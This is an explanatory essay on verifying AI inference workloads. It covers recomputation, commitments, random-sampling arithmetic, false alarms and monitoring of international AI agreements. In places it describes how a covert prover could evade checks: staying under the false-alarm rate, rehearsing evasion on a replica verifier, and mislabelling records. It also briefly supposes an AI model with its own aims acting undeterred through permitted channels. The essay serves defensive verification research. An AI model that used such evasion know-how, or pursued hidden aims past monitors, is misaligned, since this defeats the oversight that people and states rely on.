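# Verifying AI inference workloads against covert adversaries

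## What there is to check in an AI inference workload

In inference verification, an outside party, the verifier, tests claims about how another party, the prover, ran an AI model. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies. Training is the earlier stage that sets the model's internal numbers. Both consist of workloads, pieces of computation on specialised AI chips, usually in data centres that outsiders cannot see into. The prover runs the hardware and reports which model it ran, on which inputs and with which results. The verifier does not trust the prover. Much of the research assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, which cheats when it expects to escape detection and complies when detection is likely. What the verifier can test depends on the traces a request leaves as it passes through a model.

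### One request through a language model

Suppose a shopper asks an online store's chatbot when a parcel will arrive. The serving software puts the question into a template, which is fixed text with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. It then splits the result into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in the model's vocabulary. This sequence of tokens is the prompt.

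The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Qwen 3 4B, a small open model emulated on ordinary processors in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), has 36 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. At every step the chip multiplies the lists by weights, the fixed numbers that training produced. The intermediate results are the model's activations. One pass through the whole stack is called a forward pass. It ends in the logits, which are scores for every token in the vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that fit better as the next part of the reply.

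A sampling step then picks one token. Most modern inference software uses a method known as Gumbel-Max, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain. The software may first discard unlikely candidates, keeping only the *k* highest logits (top-k) or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold *p* (top-p). It then draws a random number *g* for each remaining token and chooses the token *i* with the largest value of

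ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters. At temperature zero the noise vanishes and the highest logit always wins. Say that "Tuesday" has a logit of 4.0 and "tomorrow" 3.6, and the random draws are 0.1 and 0.9. At temperature 1 the totals come to 4.1 and 4.5, and the chatbot writes "tomorrow" although the model scored it lower. The draws come from a seed, a number that fixes the whole random sequence. Anyone with the same logits and the same seed therefore gets "tomorrow" again, so the randomness of chatbot replies does not by itself prevent a check. Small rounding differences in the logits are a more stubborn obstacle.

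The model processes the full prompt in one forward pass, called prefill, and then runs another pass for each token of the reply, called decode. According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill has three to five times the throughput of decode because the chip processes many tokens in parallel. The verifier benefits from this speed because it already has the finished reply, so it can run the prompt and reply through the model in a single prefill pass and obtain the logits at every position.

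Operators make inference more efficient in two ways that complicate checking. They group requests into batches so that the model can process several in one pass, and batch size rises and falls with demand. They also quantize models, which means storing the weights in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, so the quantized copy needs fewer chips. The quantized copy also computes a slightly different function, though its replies may look much like the original's.

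### Claims and commitments

Cankaya writes the prover's claim as f(x) = y, where x is the prompt, y is the reply, and f is the whole computation that turns one into the other. The verifier can test this claim only if both sides agree on what f is. Karvonen and colleagues, who call the prover a "provider", use a specification that covers the model's architecture and weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings (temperature, top-k, top-p) and the seed. If the specification omits the precision, the prover can run a 4-bit copy of the model without violating it. If it omits the seed, many different replies to one prompt are legitimate, and the verifier can only check whether a reply was plausible. With a full specification, the verifier can use recomputation, which means running f on x again and comparing the result with y.

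The verifier will usually want to check computations after they have run, and the prover will not want to hand over all the data from them. Cryptographic hashes help with both problems. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing a single digit of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that gives the same one. When the prover hands over the hash of a record, that hash serves as a commitment, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.) describes as a short string that binds an actor to data without revealing the data. If the verifier later challenges the record, the prover reveals it to the verifier, or to a machine that both sides trust, which hashes it again and checks that the two strings match. A single hash can commit the prover to all of a model's weights.

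A commitment stops the prover from rewriting the log after learning which entries the verifier wants to see, but it is no evidence that the log is true, since the prover can commit to a false log just as easily as to an honest one. It also matters who computes the hashes, because a prover that hashes its own log can leave things out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a data link, hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover has to store the underlying data for as long as it wants to be able to demonstrate compliance.

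### Correct, complete and compliant reports

A data centre might declare that it served only model M to customers yesterday. To support this claim, it provides a commitment to the weights of M and a log of two million requests, each with its prompt, reply, seed and settings.

The verifier picks some entries and recomputes them. If the data centre had answered with a smaller model, or with a quantized copy that the specification excludes, a good test would show mismatches. Suppose that every entry matches, but a fifth of the chips spent the day serving customers with a different model, N, and the log contains none of those requests. The report is correct, in that the reported computations yield the reported outputs, but it is incomplete. Recomputing more entries would not reveal this, because the missing requests are not among them. The word "only" in the declaration is a claim about everything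 the data centre did, so whether it is true depends on what the log omits.

On another day the log covers every computation and every entry passes. But the rules allow a model to be widely deployed only after an evaluation of whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and nobody has evaluated M for this. The report is complete and correct, but the computation is not compliant. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call such a declaration "honest but non-compliant". A prover might openly declare a deployment and hope that the verifier overlooks a missing approval, or truthfully report data that contains prohibited biological sequences.

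Baker and colleagues build their framework on these distinctions, asking whether declared uses of AI hardware are accurate, whether the declared models, data and code have the required properties, and whether there are undeclared uses. They divide undeclared uses into hidden work on known clusters of chips and work on undeclared clusters, which tests of inference can do little to find. The division matters because a rational cheat will choose the part of the regime where it is least likely to be caught, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of the weakest part. Even excellent recomputation helps little if the verifier cannot detect missing entries.

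Testing for completeness also depends partly on testing for correctness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets others verify the entries, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This works only if the entries are correct, because an inflated entry would hide spare chip-hours.

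### Who wants the answers

Customers who use a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to someone else's hardware, have the simplest problem. They pay for one model but cannot see which one produces the replies. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a provider that charges for Llama-3.1-70B but secretly runs Llama-2-7B, which needs far less memory and processing power. The replies alone are a poor guide to which model produced them. Sun and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell the outputs of a 13-billion-weight Llama model from those of six smaller models, and it rejected 36.1% of the genuine outputs and accepted 58.9% of the substitutes. This was only one modest classifier, but it had 90,000 training prompts, many more than most customers would collect. These customers need correctness and have little interest in what else the provider's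 chips were doing.

Model weights are the main asset of the laboratories that develop them, and verification can help protect the weights or risk exposing them. A thief with access to an inference server might smuggle data out inside ordinary-looking replies. Cankaya lists such hidden messages among the things that unverifiable outputs make possible, and a laboratory can limit them by using recomputation on its own servers. But a laboratory that has to prove something to outsiders risks exposing its weights because, as Baker and colleagues note, its declarations of computer use would contain its core intellectual property.

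China, the European Union and California already have binding rules on generative AI, and Cankaya and colleagues cite these rules as one reason to build verification tools. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that operators produce receipts for inference workloads. Operators could use these receipts to show that a deployed model had passed a required evaluation, or that safeguards against military or malicious use were running during the workload.

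Verification is hardest between states that are party to an agreement. Harack and colleagues argue that many states would not bind themselves unless they could tell whether their counterparts were bound too. A rival state has the means to falsify logs and a motive to hide whole workloads, and it will refuse to show inspectors its secrets. An agreement on what AI hardware may do requires all three of correctness, completeness and compliance.

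### Two cases from 2025 without a known cheat

Inference also goes wrong by accident, and can do so for weeks before anyone is sure. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, so any vendor can host them. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the company complained that K2's performance was inconsistent across vendors and that customers had no easy way to check it. It responded with a public test of tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to call an outside program such as a search engine. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test sends a vendor a fixed set of prompts and compares when and how the model calls tools there and on Moonshot's own service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to the reference on these coarse statistics.

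In its later account, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, Moonshot traced a significant portion of the anomalous scores to wrong sampling settings and did not accuse the vendors of swapping models. It also found a subtler gap between its own service and those of third parties, which it called widespread after testing many providers. Its enlarged test suite includes long mathematical answers because short tests can miss the damage from quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

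vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how much can go wrong even with the right weights. It is a developer's account of running Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program. On a test of roughly 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 successful tool calls, while the developer's first attempt made 218. The main fault was that the software left the marker that opens the model's turn out of the template, so the model continued the user's text instead of answering it. Another fault put stray brackets into the prompt, and an over-strict parser rejected valid calls. Fixing these faults raised the count to about a thousand. More than 300 calls still failed validation, often because the model called tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with an extra component. The f in f(x) = y therefore has to include the template, the parser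 and any such filter, or an honest vendor will fail the check. Tool-call statistics alone may not distinguish a vendor with a broken template from one that has substituted a cheaper model.

The second case happened inside the company that made the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes overlapping faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September of that year. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. From 25 August, a faulty configuration gave high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. Around the same time, a change to the sampling code exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into chip instructions.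 The bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Karvonen and colleagues present these last two faults as a single bug, but the postmortem describes them separately. Anthropic rolled back the sampling change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and, after user reports consistent with the same bug, for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

Anthropic took weeks to find the faults, even though it had the weights, the code and the servers. Its routine evaluations did not show the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The compiler bug appeared only at certain batch sizes and for certain model configurations, and switching debugging tools on or off could change whether it appeared. Recomputation ought to catch faults like the two token-level ones, since a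 correct run with the same seed would seldom have chosen those tokens.

Complaints from users do not show where a fault lies either. When Claude users again reported worse answers in 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to changes in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic could immediately confirm that its inference layer was unaffected, but its customers had to trust that this was true.

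## Covert adversaries and the arithmetic of random checks

Recomputing every request would take a sizeable share of the computing power that the prover used. Verifiers therefore plan to check a small random sample and rely on the risk of exposure to deter cheating. This works only if the prover fears exposure and the sample has a fair chance of containing a false record.

### Semi-honest, malicious and covert adversaries

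The concept of a covert adversary comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), which expands a 2007 conference paper, is about secure multiparty computation, in which parties who distrust each other compute something from their private inputs without revealing them. In an electronic auction, for instance, the bidders want to know who won but keep the losing bids secret.

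Cryptographers had mainly considered two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way. Protocols that withstand only semi-honest adversaries are fast, but they suit parties who already essentially trust each other. When Aumann and Lindell wrote, very few protocols that withstand malicious adversaries were efficient enough to use.

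A covert adversary is willing to break the protocol in any way, provided nobody notices. Aumann and Lindell think this describes many parties in business, politics and diplomacy, who cannot risk the embarrassment and bad press of being caught. In inference verification, a semi-honest prover would run exactly what it declared, so there would be no false records to find. A malicious prover might keep cheating after being caught, in which case a failed check would alert the verifier without deterring the prover.

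Aumann and Lindell formally define cheating by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one in which an incorruptible third party collects the inputs, does the computation and returns the results. An adversary cheats successfully if it achieves something that would be impossible in the imaginary protocol, such as reading another bidder's offer. Under this definition, an adversary that uses pseudorandom numbers where the protocol requires truly random ones has not cheated, even though it has deviated from the instructions.

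The deterrence factor, a number ε between 0 and 1, measures the strength of the protection. If an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability c, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε · c. With ε = 1/2, they have at least a 50% chance of catching an adversary that would otherwise always succeed. The required detection rate scales with c because an adversary may behave honestly in 99 runs out of 100, and no protocol could catch it in half of all runs. The definition makes no assumption about how much risk the adversary will accept. Aumann and Lindell rejected a simpler version that covered only adversaries whose messages look honest, because it would not protect against one willing to take a one-in-a-million risk of being caught.

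One of their protocols shows how random checks produce a deterrence factor. One party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of the computation. The other opens all but one of them to see whether they are in order, and uses the copy that remains. A single doctored copy escapes only if it happens to be the unopened one, which has a probability of 1/ℓ. The protocol also splits each bit of input into *m* random shares, and the two measures together give

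ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

With ℓ = m = 3, this comes to 1/2, and with ℓ = m = 10 to about 9/10. A verifier of AI inference also relies on the prover not knowing which records will be opened, but it can open only a tiny fraction of them, so it has to compensate with a larger penalty.

### When cheating stops paying

In the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements between rival states and gives the condition that the likelihood of detection times the loss from getting caught must exceed the expected gain.

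To put this in symbols, let *p* be the probability of detection, G what the prover gains by cheating undetected, and L what it loses if the verifier catches it. Compliance brings neither. If detection also wipes out the gain, the average result of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating therefore fails to pay when

pL > (1 − p)G, or p > G/(G + L)

If the loss is ten times the gain, *p* must exceed 1/11, or about 9%.

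The amount of checking needed to deter cheating depends on whether a prover that is caught keeps its gain. Aumann and Lindell give several versions of their definition. In one, the adversary obtains the other parties' secrets even when they catch it, and in the strongest it then learns nothing. They compare the weaker version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. With recomputation after the fact, the prover often keeps its gain too, because it has already used the model's answers by the time a check fails. The average result of cheating is then G − pL, so p must exceed G/L. For a loss ten times the gain, this raises the threshold only from 1/11 to 1/10. But if the loss only equals the gain, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 1, and no amount of checking will deter the prover.

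Nobody knows G or L for a state. Cankaya's working paper assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government acting together with all its domestic companies. Its gain might be a military lead, and its loss might be sanctions or a rival resuming a race the agreement had stopped. A government that expects a secret head start to be decisive could value G at ten times L, and then even a 90% chance of detection would not deter it.

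Repetition helps the verifier. A prover that cheats every day and faces a 1/11 chance of being caught each time has only about a 6% chance of lasting 30 days. Cankaya says this reverses the usual problem in computer security. An open attacker can try again after every failure, but a covert one loses once a single attempt is detected, so the defender can layer several imperfect mechanisms.

The penalty must also be credible, and imposing it often depends on others. Aumann and Lindell require that honest parties declare a party a cheat only if it did cheat. But in their original model, the honest party cannot prove the cheating to anyone else, and *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) attributes the absence of such protocols from many practical settings to this gap. Asharov and Orlandi extended the model in 2012 so that the honest party can produce a proof of cheating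 that any third party can check. States would need something similar, since allies asked to join in sanctions would otherwise have to choose between two governments' conflicting claims. If a prover has signed a commitment to a false record, anyone who holds the record can repeat the computation and see the mismatch. But the third party must then either see confidential data or trust the machine that examined it.

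### How many records to check

Suppose that a share *q* of the records in a log is false. A record drawn at random is honest with probability 1 − q. If the verifier draws *k* records independently, they are all honest with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The chance of drawing at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Cankaya's paper on bit-exact inference calculates the chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records. With 3,200 random checks, the chance that every checked record is honest is about 4%, so the verifier has a 96% chance of catching the prover.

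The formula also gives the value of a clean audit. After 3,000 checks without a mismatch, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the records are false, meaning that a larger share would have produced a hit at least 95 times in 100. As a rule of thumb, the share that a clean audit leaves open is three divided by the number of checks. The working paper gives these values:

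| Checks | Largest false share left open by a clean audit (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1% false share | Chance of catching a 0.1% false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | ~100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | ~100% | 99.995% |

The formula does not include the total number of records. A data centre that handles a million requests a day and a fleet that handles 17 billion need the same 3,200 checks, because each draw hits a false record with probability *q* in either case. Likewise, an opinion poll of a large country does not need more respondents than a poll of a small one. The formula is an approximation that holds when the log is much longer than the sample. If the sample is a noticeable part of the log, the verifier's odds are slightly better, because it can avoid drawing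 the same record twice.

This is why random checks seem to take so little work. In the working paper's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day. Roughly 11,000 checks, or one for every 1.6 million requests, would rule out a false share above 0.028%. But 0.028% of 17 billion is almost 4.8 million requests a day. In the data centre with a million requests, the same share would be 280. The number of checks needed to limit the share of false records doesn't depend on fleet size, but the number of false records that share allows grows with the fleet.

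The verifier does not need a 96% chance of detection if a lower one already deters the prover. Combining the sampling formula with the deterrence condition gives the smallest number of daily checks that makes it unprofitable to misreport 0.1% of a day's records:

| Loss if caught | Checks needed if detection cancels the gain | Checks needed if the prover keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the gain | 96 | 106 |
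| Twice the gain | 406 | 693 |
| Equal to the gain | 693 | No number is enough |
| A tenth of the gain | 2,397 | No number is enough |

With a heavy penalty, about a hundred checks are enough where thousands would otherwise be needed. But designing an agreement around the top row would be risky, because the verifier can only guess at the prover's own estimate of the ratio of loss to gain. Extra checks are a modest expense by comparison. For a model with 100 billion active weights, Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could recompute a useful sample.

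### Assumptions behind the formula

The 96% figure assumes independent draws, and Cankaya's example may not satisfy this assumption. Its 3,200 requests are 50 batches of 64. If false requests are scattered randomly across batches, the calculation is about right. But if every request in a false batch is false, the verifier has effectively made only 50 draws, and its chance of catching a prover that misreports 0.1% of its batches falls to about 5%. Drawing each of the 3,200 requests separately from the whole log would bring the chance back to 96%, provided that the verifier can recompute a request without recomputing the rest of its batch.

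The prover must also be unable to predict which records will be checked, or it could record those honestly and falsify the rest. The verifier therefore chooses them only after the prover has committed to the log. In the working paper's design, a prover that cannot produce data matching a challenged hash fails the challenge, so it cannot avoid failure by losing an incriminating record.

The formula also covers only the records in the log, so evidence that the log is complete has to come from elsewhere.

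The calculation also assumes that a false record always fails the check. If it fails with a probability of only *s*, the share of records that the verifier can detect as false drops from *q* to *sq*. With *s* at one half, 3,200 checks catch a prover that misreports 0.1% of its records about 80% of the time instead of 96%. If *s* is near zero, the sample size hardly matters. Cankaya concedes that a prover could secretly rehearse evasion on a replica of the verification system and then try only what had worked there. The prover could learn this way whether a false record passes the check, but not which records the verifier will pick. To reduce the risk, Cankaya proposes several independent layers of detection, all of which a prover would have to defeat at once on every attempt.

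Finally, the penalty has to come in time. Stored commitments let a verifier find a violation months later, but that is of little use if the prover has already gained an advantage that no sanction can reverse.

### Seventeen requests a day

In a fleet that serves 17 billion requests a day, a prover that cheats on one request in a billion cheats on 17 a day, each of which could be a long technical consultation with a powerful model. A verifier that checks 3,200 requests a day has about a three-in-a-million chance of drawing one of the 17. If the prover cheated at this rate every day, the verifier would take about 850 years on average to draw the first one. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one each day, the verifier would have to check about a sixth of all requests. A heavier penalty could not easily make up for the low chance of detection, because the prover's loss if caught would have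 to be more than 300,000 times its gain from cheating.

Cankaya's paper on bit-exact inference states this limit, saying that the calculation works against an adversary that tries to misreport a percentage of large-scale inference. The working paper sets a similar goal, that evasion should either be very likely to be caught or be "too small to be consequential". Whether 17 requests meet the second condition depends on whether so few can do harm.

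For many violations, the gain grows roughly in line with the number of false records, and so does the chance of detection. An operator that substitutes a cheaper model saves money on each request, so a few substitutions are not worth the trouble. Serving an unapproved model to the public means answering many people. A state that wanted to speed up its AI research with thousands of automated researchers would need them to work around the clock, and a large influence campaign needs a steady supply of text.

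Other violations need very few requests. Cankaya lists helping unapproved users with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear work among the uses an agreement might forbid. A handful of good answers could be enough for that, and perhaps for planning a single cyberattack. Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect. The record may be truthful, in which case recomputation would match it and only someone who examined the content would notice the violation. The sampling formula applies to this screening too, and at one request in a billion the odds of detection are equally poor.

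The verifier can improve these odds by sampling some kinds of record more heavily. In Cankaya's design, the prover may label its records so that the verifier can aim its challenges at particular kinds of data. The verifier does not have to trust the labels, because it can check them too. Suppose that a million requests a day concern advanced biology, including the 17 forbidden ones. If the verifier uses all 3,200 checks on this group, its chance of a hit is about 5% a day and almost 80% over a month. A false label would take a forbidden request out of the group, but it would also be a second violation that the verifier could detect. It also helps that the prover must keep old records, because the verifier can recheck them later with better software, and the prover has to guess today what that software will find.

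Cankaya leaves open how much covert inference would matter and puts the question to readers of the working paper. No one can choose *k* for an agreement without some answer. If the agreement is meant to slow down AI development, most violations that would be useful to the violator will be large, and sampling is well suited to detecting them. If it must also prevent individual dangerous answers, it would have to rely mainly on safeguards that act on every request before the model answers, rather than on random recomputation.

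### Failed checks on honest computations

So far we have assumed that every failed check means a false record. In practice, a check can also fail because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the evaluation software misjudged an edge case, and as the working paper points out, a mismatch does not show its own cause. If the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and each check of an honest computation has a 0.01% chance of failing, a facility that never cheats will fail about one check a day.

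If the verifier treats every such failure as a breach, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as an example of where ambiguous technical evidence can lead. If the verifier ignores these failures, the prover can cheat and blame any failed check on a malfunction.

False punishment also weakens the incentive to comply. If an honest prover is punished with probability *a*, compliance costs it *aL* on average, and the deterrence condition becomes

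(p − a)L > (1 − p)G

where *p* is now the total probability that a cheating prover is punished, rightly or by accident. With 10,000 checks a day and a penalty for any failure, an honest prover would face punishment on 63% of days. One that misreported 0.01% of its records would face it on 86%. The honest prover would have little reason to stay in the agreement at all.

To protect an honest prover, the verifier might instead react only to six or more failures in one day. In the honest facility, that would happen by chance about once in four and a half years, which both sides would probably accept. A prover that misreports 0.1% of its records would average 11 failures a day and reach the threshold on 96% of days. One that misreports 0.01% would average two a day and reach it on fewer than 2% of days, even though the verifier would sample at least one of its false records on 63% of days.

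Counting failed checks over a longer period recovers part of the loss. Over 30 days, the honest facility would fail about 30 checks and the prover that misreports 0.01% would fail about 60, a gap far too wide to be chance. But a prover that misreports 0.001% would fail about 33, which is within the normal variation for an honest facility. Violations well below the false-alarm rate therefore remain hidden for a long time. The comparison also requires both sides to know how often honest computations fail, so Cankaya wants the system tested before deployment to find the typical false alarms and their causes.

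A suspicious monthly total still does not identify which records are false. Aumann and Lindell describe a similar problem in a coin-tossing protocol where the adversary makes 1 come up twice as often as 0. The bias is obvious over many tosses, but no single 1 is evidence of cheating because fair tosses also produce 1s. They therefore require cheating to be detected within the individual run. A verifier of AI inference may instead have to start from a suspicious rate and work back towards individual records.

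### From a failed check to an accusation

Repeating a failed check removes some false alarms. If the failures come from random faults in the verifier's own recomputation, an honest record will fail twice in a row only once in 100 million checks, or about once in 27 years at 10,000 checks a day. But if a bit flipped on the prover's chip during the original run, or somebody logged a software setting incorrectly, the error is part of the record. Every recomputation will then fail to match it, so repetition cannot distinguish these honest mistakes from fraud.

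In the working paper, therefore, data that is missing or does not match its commitment immediately counts against the prover. A recomputation with the wrong result only opens an investigation, because the prover may have declared false settings or a different workload, or there may have been a technical problem. Cankaya also lets the prover and the verifier each use their own trusted computer to examine the data. If the two computers' outputs differ, no result leaves the facility and the discrepancy is investigated.

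For the investigation, Cankaya asks for a procedure with escalating levels of disclosure, agreed in advance, that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice. The choice of levels is partly a political question, which the working paper leaves open. An early step could be to recompute other records from the same chip and hour. A faulty chip would probably spoil many unrelated requests, including ones the prover had no reason to falsify. If the mismatches were confined to one customer or one kind of request, a malfunction would be harder to believe. Later steps might give inspectors access to maintenance logs or to the chip itself.

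Each of these steps reveals more about the prover's business, so false alarms harm an honest prover even if it is eventually cleared. A dishonest verifier could also exploit them by having a device it controls produce faults on purpose, each leaking one bit of confidential information. Cankaya proposes agreeing beforehand on a fault budget, a rate above which faults are suspicious in themselves.

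This weakens the claim that sampling needs to catch a covert adversary only once. A single failed check deters cheating only if it reliably indicates cheating. If honest provers sometimes fail checks too, a cheating prover may not have to evade the sample. It could keep its violations within the usual rate of false alarms, and the verifier would gradually get used to dismissing failed checks.

Cankaya replies, in the paper on bit-exact inference, that the numerical noise can be removed. If the prover records its hardware, software and batch sizes, a verifier can reproduce the rounding errors exactly, so each check either passes or fails. According to Cankaya, this leaves no plausible deniability in the numerical output. The argument works for rounding, since a prover could no longer blame a mismatch on the normal imprecision of AI chips. It could still blame a flipped bit or a logging mistake,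 but these should be rare enough to investigate one by one.

The reply does not extend to compliance. To decide whether a use is forbidden, the working paper proposes inspector agents, AI systems that read the records and give a verdict. That verdict is a judgement, which exact arithmetic does not make more reliable. An inspector may well flag a vaccine laboratory's question about a virus even when the computation behind the answer matches exactly. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which would be very good for such judgements, each million honest workloads would produce a hundred flags. The working paper lists a low false-alarm rate and resistance to manipulation among the open research problems for these inspectors. Its questions for readers include which procedure for attributing blame would satisfy both parties, and what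 AI verification could borrow from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear agreements.

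## Whether monitoring agreements need verifiable computation

States could monitor an AI agreement without recomputing anything, by counting chips, interviewing engineers, rewarding whistleblowers and looking for data centres in satellite images. But in the paper on bit-exact inference, Cankaya calls verifying claims about AI workloads a prerequisite for credible governance of covert adversaries.

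A monitoring agreement needs computations that an outsider can check if four premises are all true: parties gain by breaking the rules, they comply only if detection is likely, the violations that matter show up only in individual workloads, and evidence about those workloads deters violations only if the verifier can test it. These premises are more plausible for some rules than for others.

### What a party gains by cheating

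A state that restrains its AI industry while a rival does not may fall behind without becoming any safer. Baker and colleagues give the example of an insecurely developed AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. A state that secures its own systems still faces terrorists who use another country's. Each party therefore wants the others to comply but may be tempted to exempt itself. Companies face similar pressure, and Baker and colleagues cite cases in which leading AI developers fell short of their own safety commitments.

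The temptation to break an agreement depends on what it forbids. An essay in the defence and strategy publication War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical agreement under which China and the United States must declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them, but neither has to stop. If neither expects a small lead to become permanent, both may value early warning more than secrecy, because a surprise would force them into an expensive catch-up effort. If a lead would be permanent, the leader has little reason to sign, and better monitoring would not change that.

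Fear of the technology could also weaken the temptation to cheat. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, opens with alarm at the prospect that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from winning the race to build it. Yet the preamble states that the treaty's stability relies on the ability to verify compliance. Verification is still needed because a single government that doubted the danger could break the treaty, and the others could not be sure what it believed.

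### Detection without a formal test

Nuclear arms control is evidence that rivals can keep an agreement when each can check on the other. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. Russian inspectors checked American output in Utah.

States have also made agreements that nobody systematically verifies, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no standing international verification regime. But the convention's history is a reason to want verification, because the Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a large weapons programme, as Russia acknowledged in 1992.

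A better objection is that sources outside the agreement can detect violations. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. In nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can also count as a sign of guilt. So even if deterrence requires a high chance of detection, a technical check does not necessarily have to provide it.

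Deterrence also works only on parties that care about getting caught. A reader of Cankaya's working paper noted in a comment that its threat model includes only human coalitions. An AI model with aims of its own might pursue them through permitted channels, and the records would then match the computation. The risk of later punishment might not deter such a model.

### Totals or individual workloads

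Cankaya's working paper lists rules that China and the United States might agree on. Developers would keep their models' written reasoning readable so that humans could monitor it. They would report every AI system and include a commitment to each saved version. They would deploy only approved systems, even inside their own companies. The rules would also forbid certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns.

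Cankaya expects that totals, such as the number of operations used to train a model or the share of computing power used for inference, would reveal little about compliance with such rules. If a data centre uses 90% of its chip time for inference, that figure is the same whether the chips serve an approved or an unapproved model, and whether the replies help schoolchildren or a propaganda office. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that uniquely identifies every forward pass, because a verifier could in principle check it against any rule. In the working paper, Cankaya also asks readers whether this is "trying too much".

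Agreements that limit training may need verifiable computation. In *Is a pause enforceable*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI treaties and tabulate the computing thresholds they suggest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) propose a treaty of this type in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit the scale of training and prohibit dangerous research. They believe it would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if states implemented it today, although advances in AI could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist.

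A verifier could restrict training without reading any requests. Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients, the corrections they calculate for the model's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights, one set of gradients at 16 bits each comes to 140 gigabytes, while a reply of a thousand tokens takes a few kilobytes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using this difference. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections to each other but a slow connection to the outside, with enough capacity for text but not for gradients. The group could then serve customers but not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. This would probably take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to the code.

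*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a developer of verification tools, gives examples of claims a verifier might have to test. One is that certain chips do only inference, which the slow connection would help to show. Another is that the model a company runs on those chips, perhaps for its own AI research, has passed certain evaluations. The slow connection does not reveal which model the chips are serving, so to test this claim the verifier needs evidence about the computations themselves.

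Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that power draw and other high-level measurements may distinguish training from deployment but are too coarse to fully meet any of the framework's goals. Totals may also become less useful over time. According to the essay in War on the Rocks, better algorithms change the relationship between computing power and capability, so a training run under a fixed limit may produce a more capable model in a few years than it would today.

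The third premise is therefore true of rules about which model runs and what it does, but not of every rule worth having.

### Records that nobody can test

If a rule does depend on individual workloads, giving inspectors the operator's complete logs and access to the building would help less than it seems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without suitable tools. The logs also don't raise the risk of detection if the inspector cannot test them.

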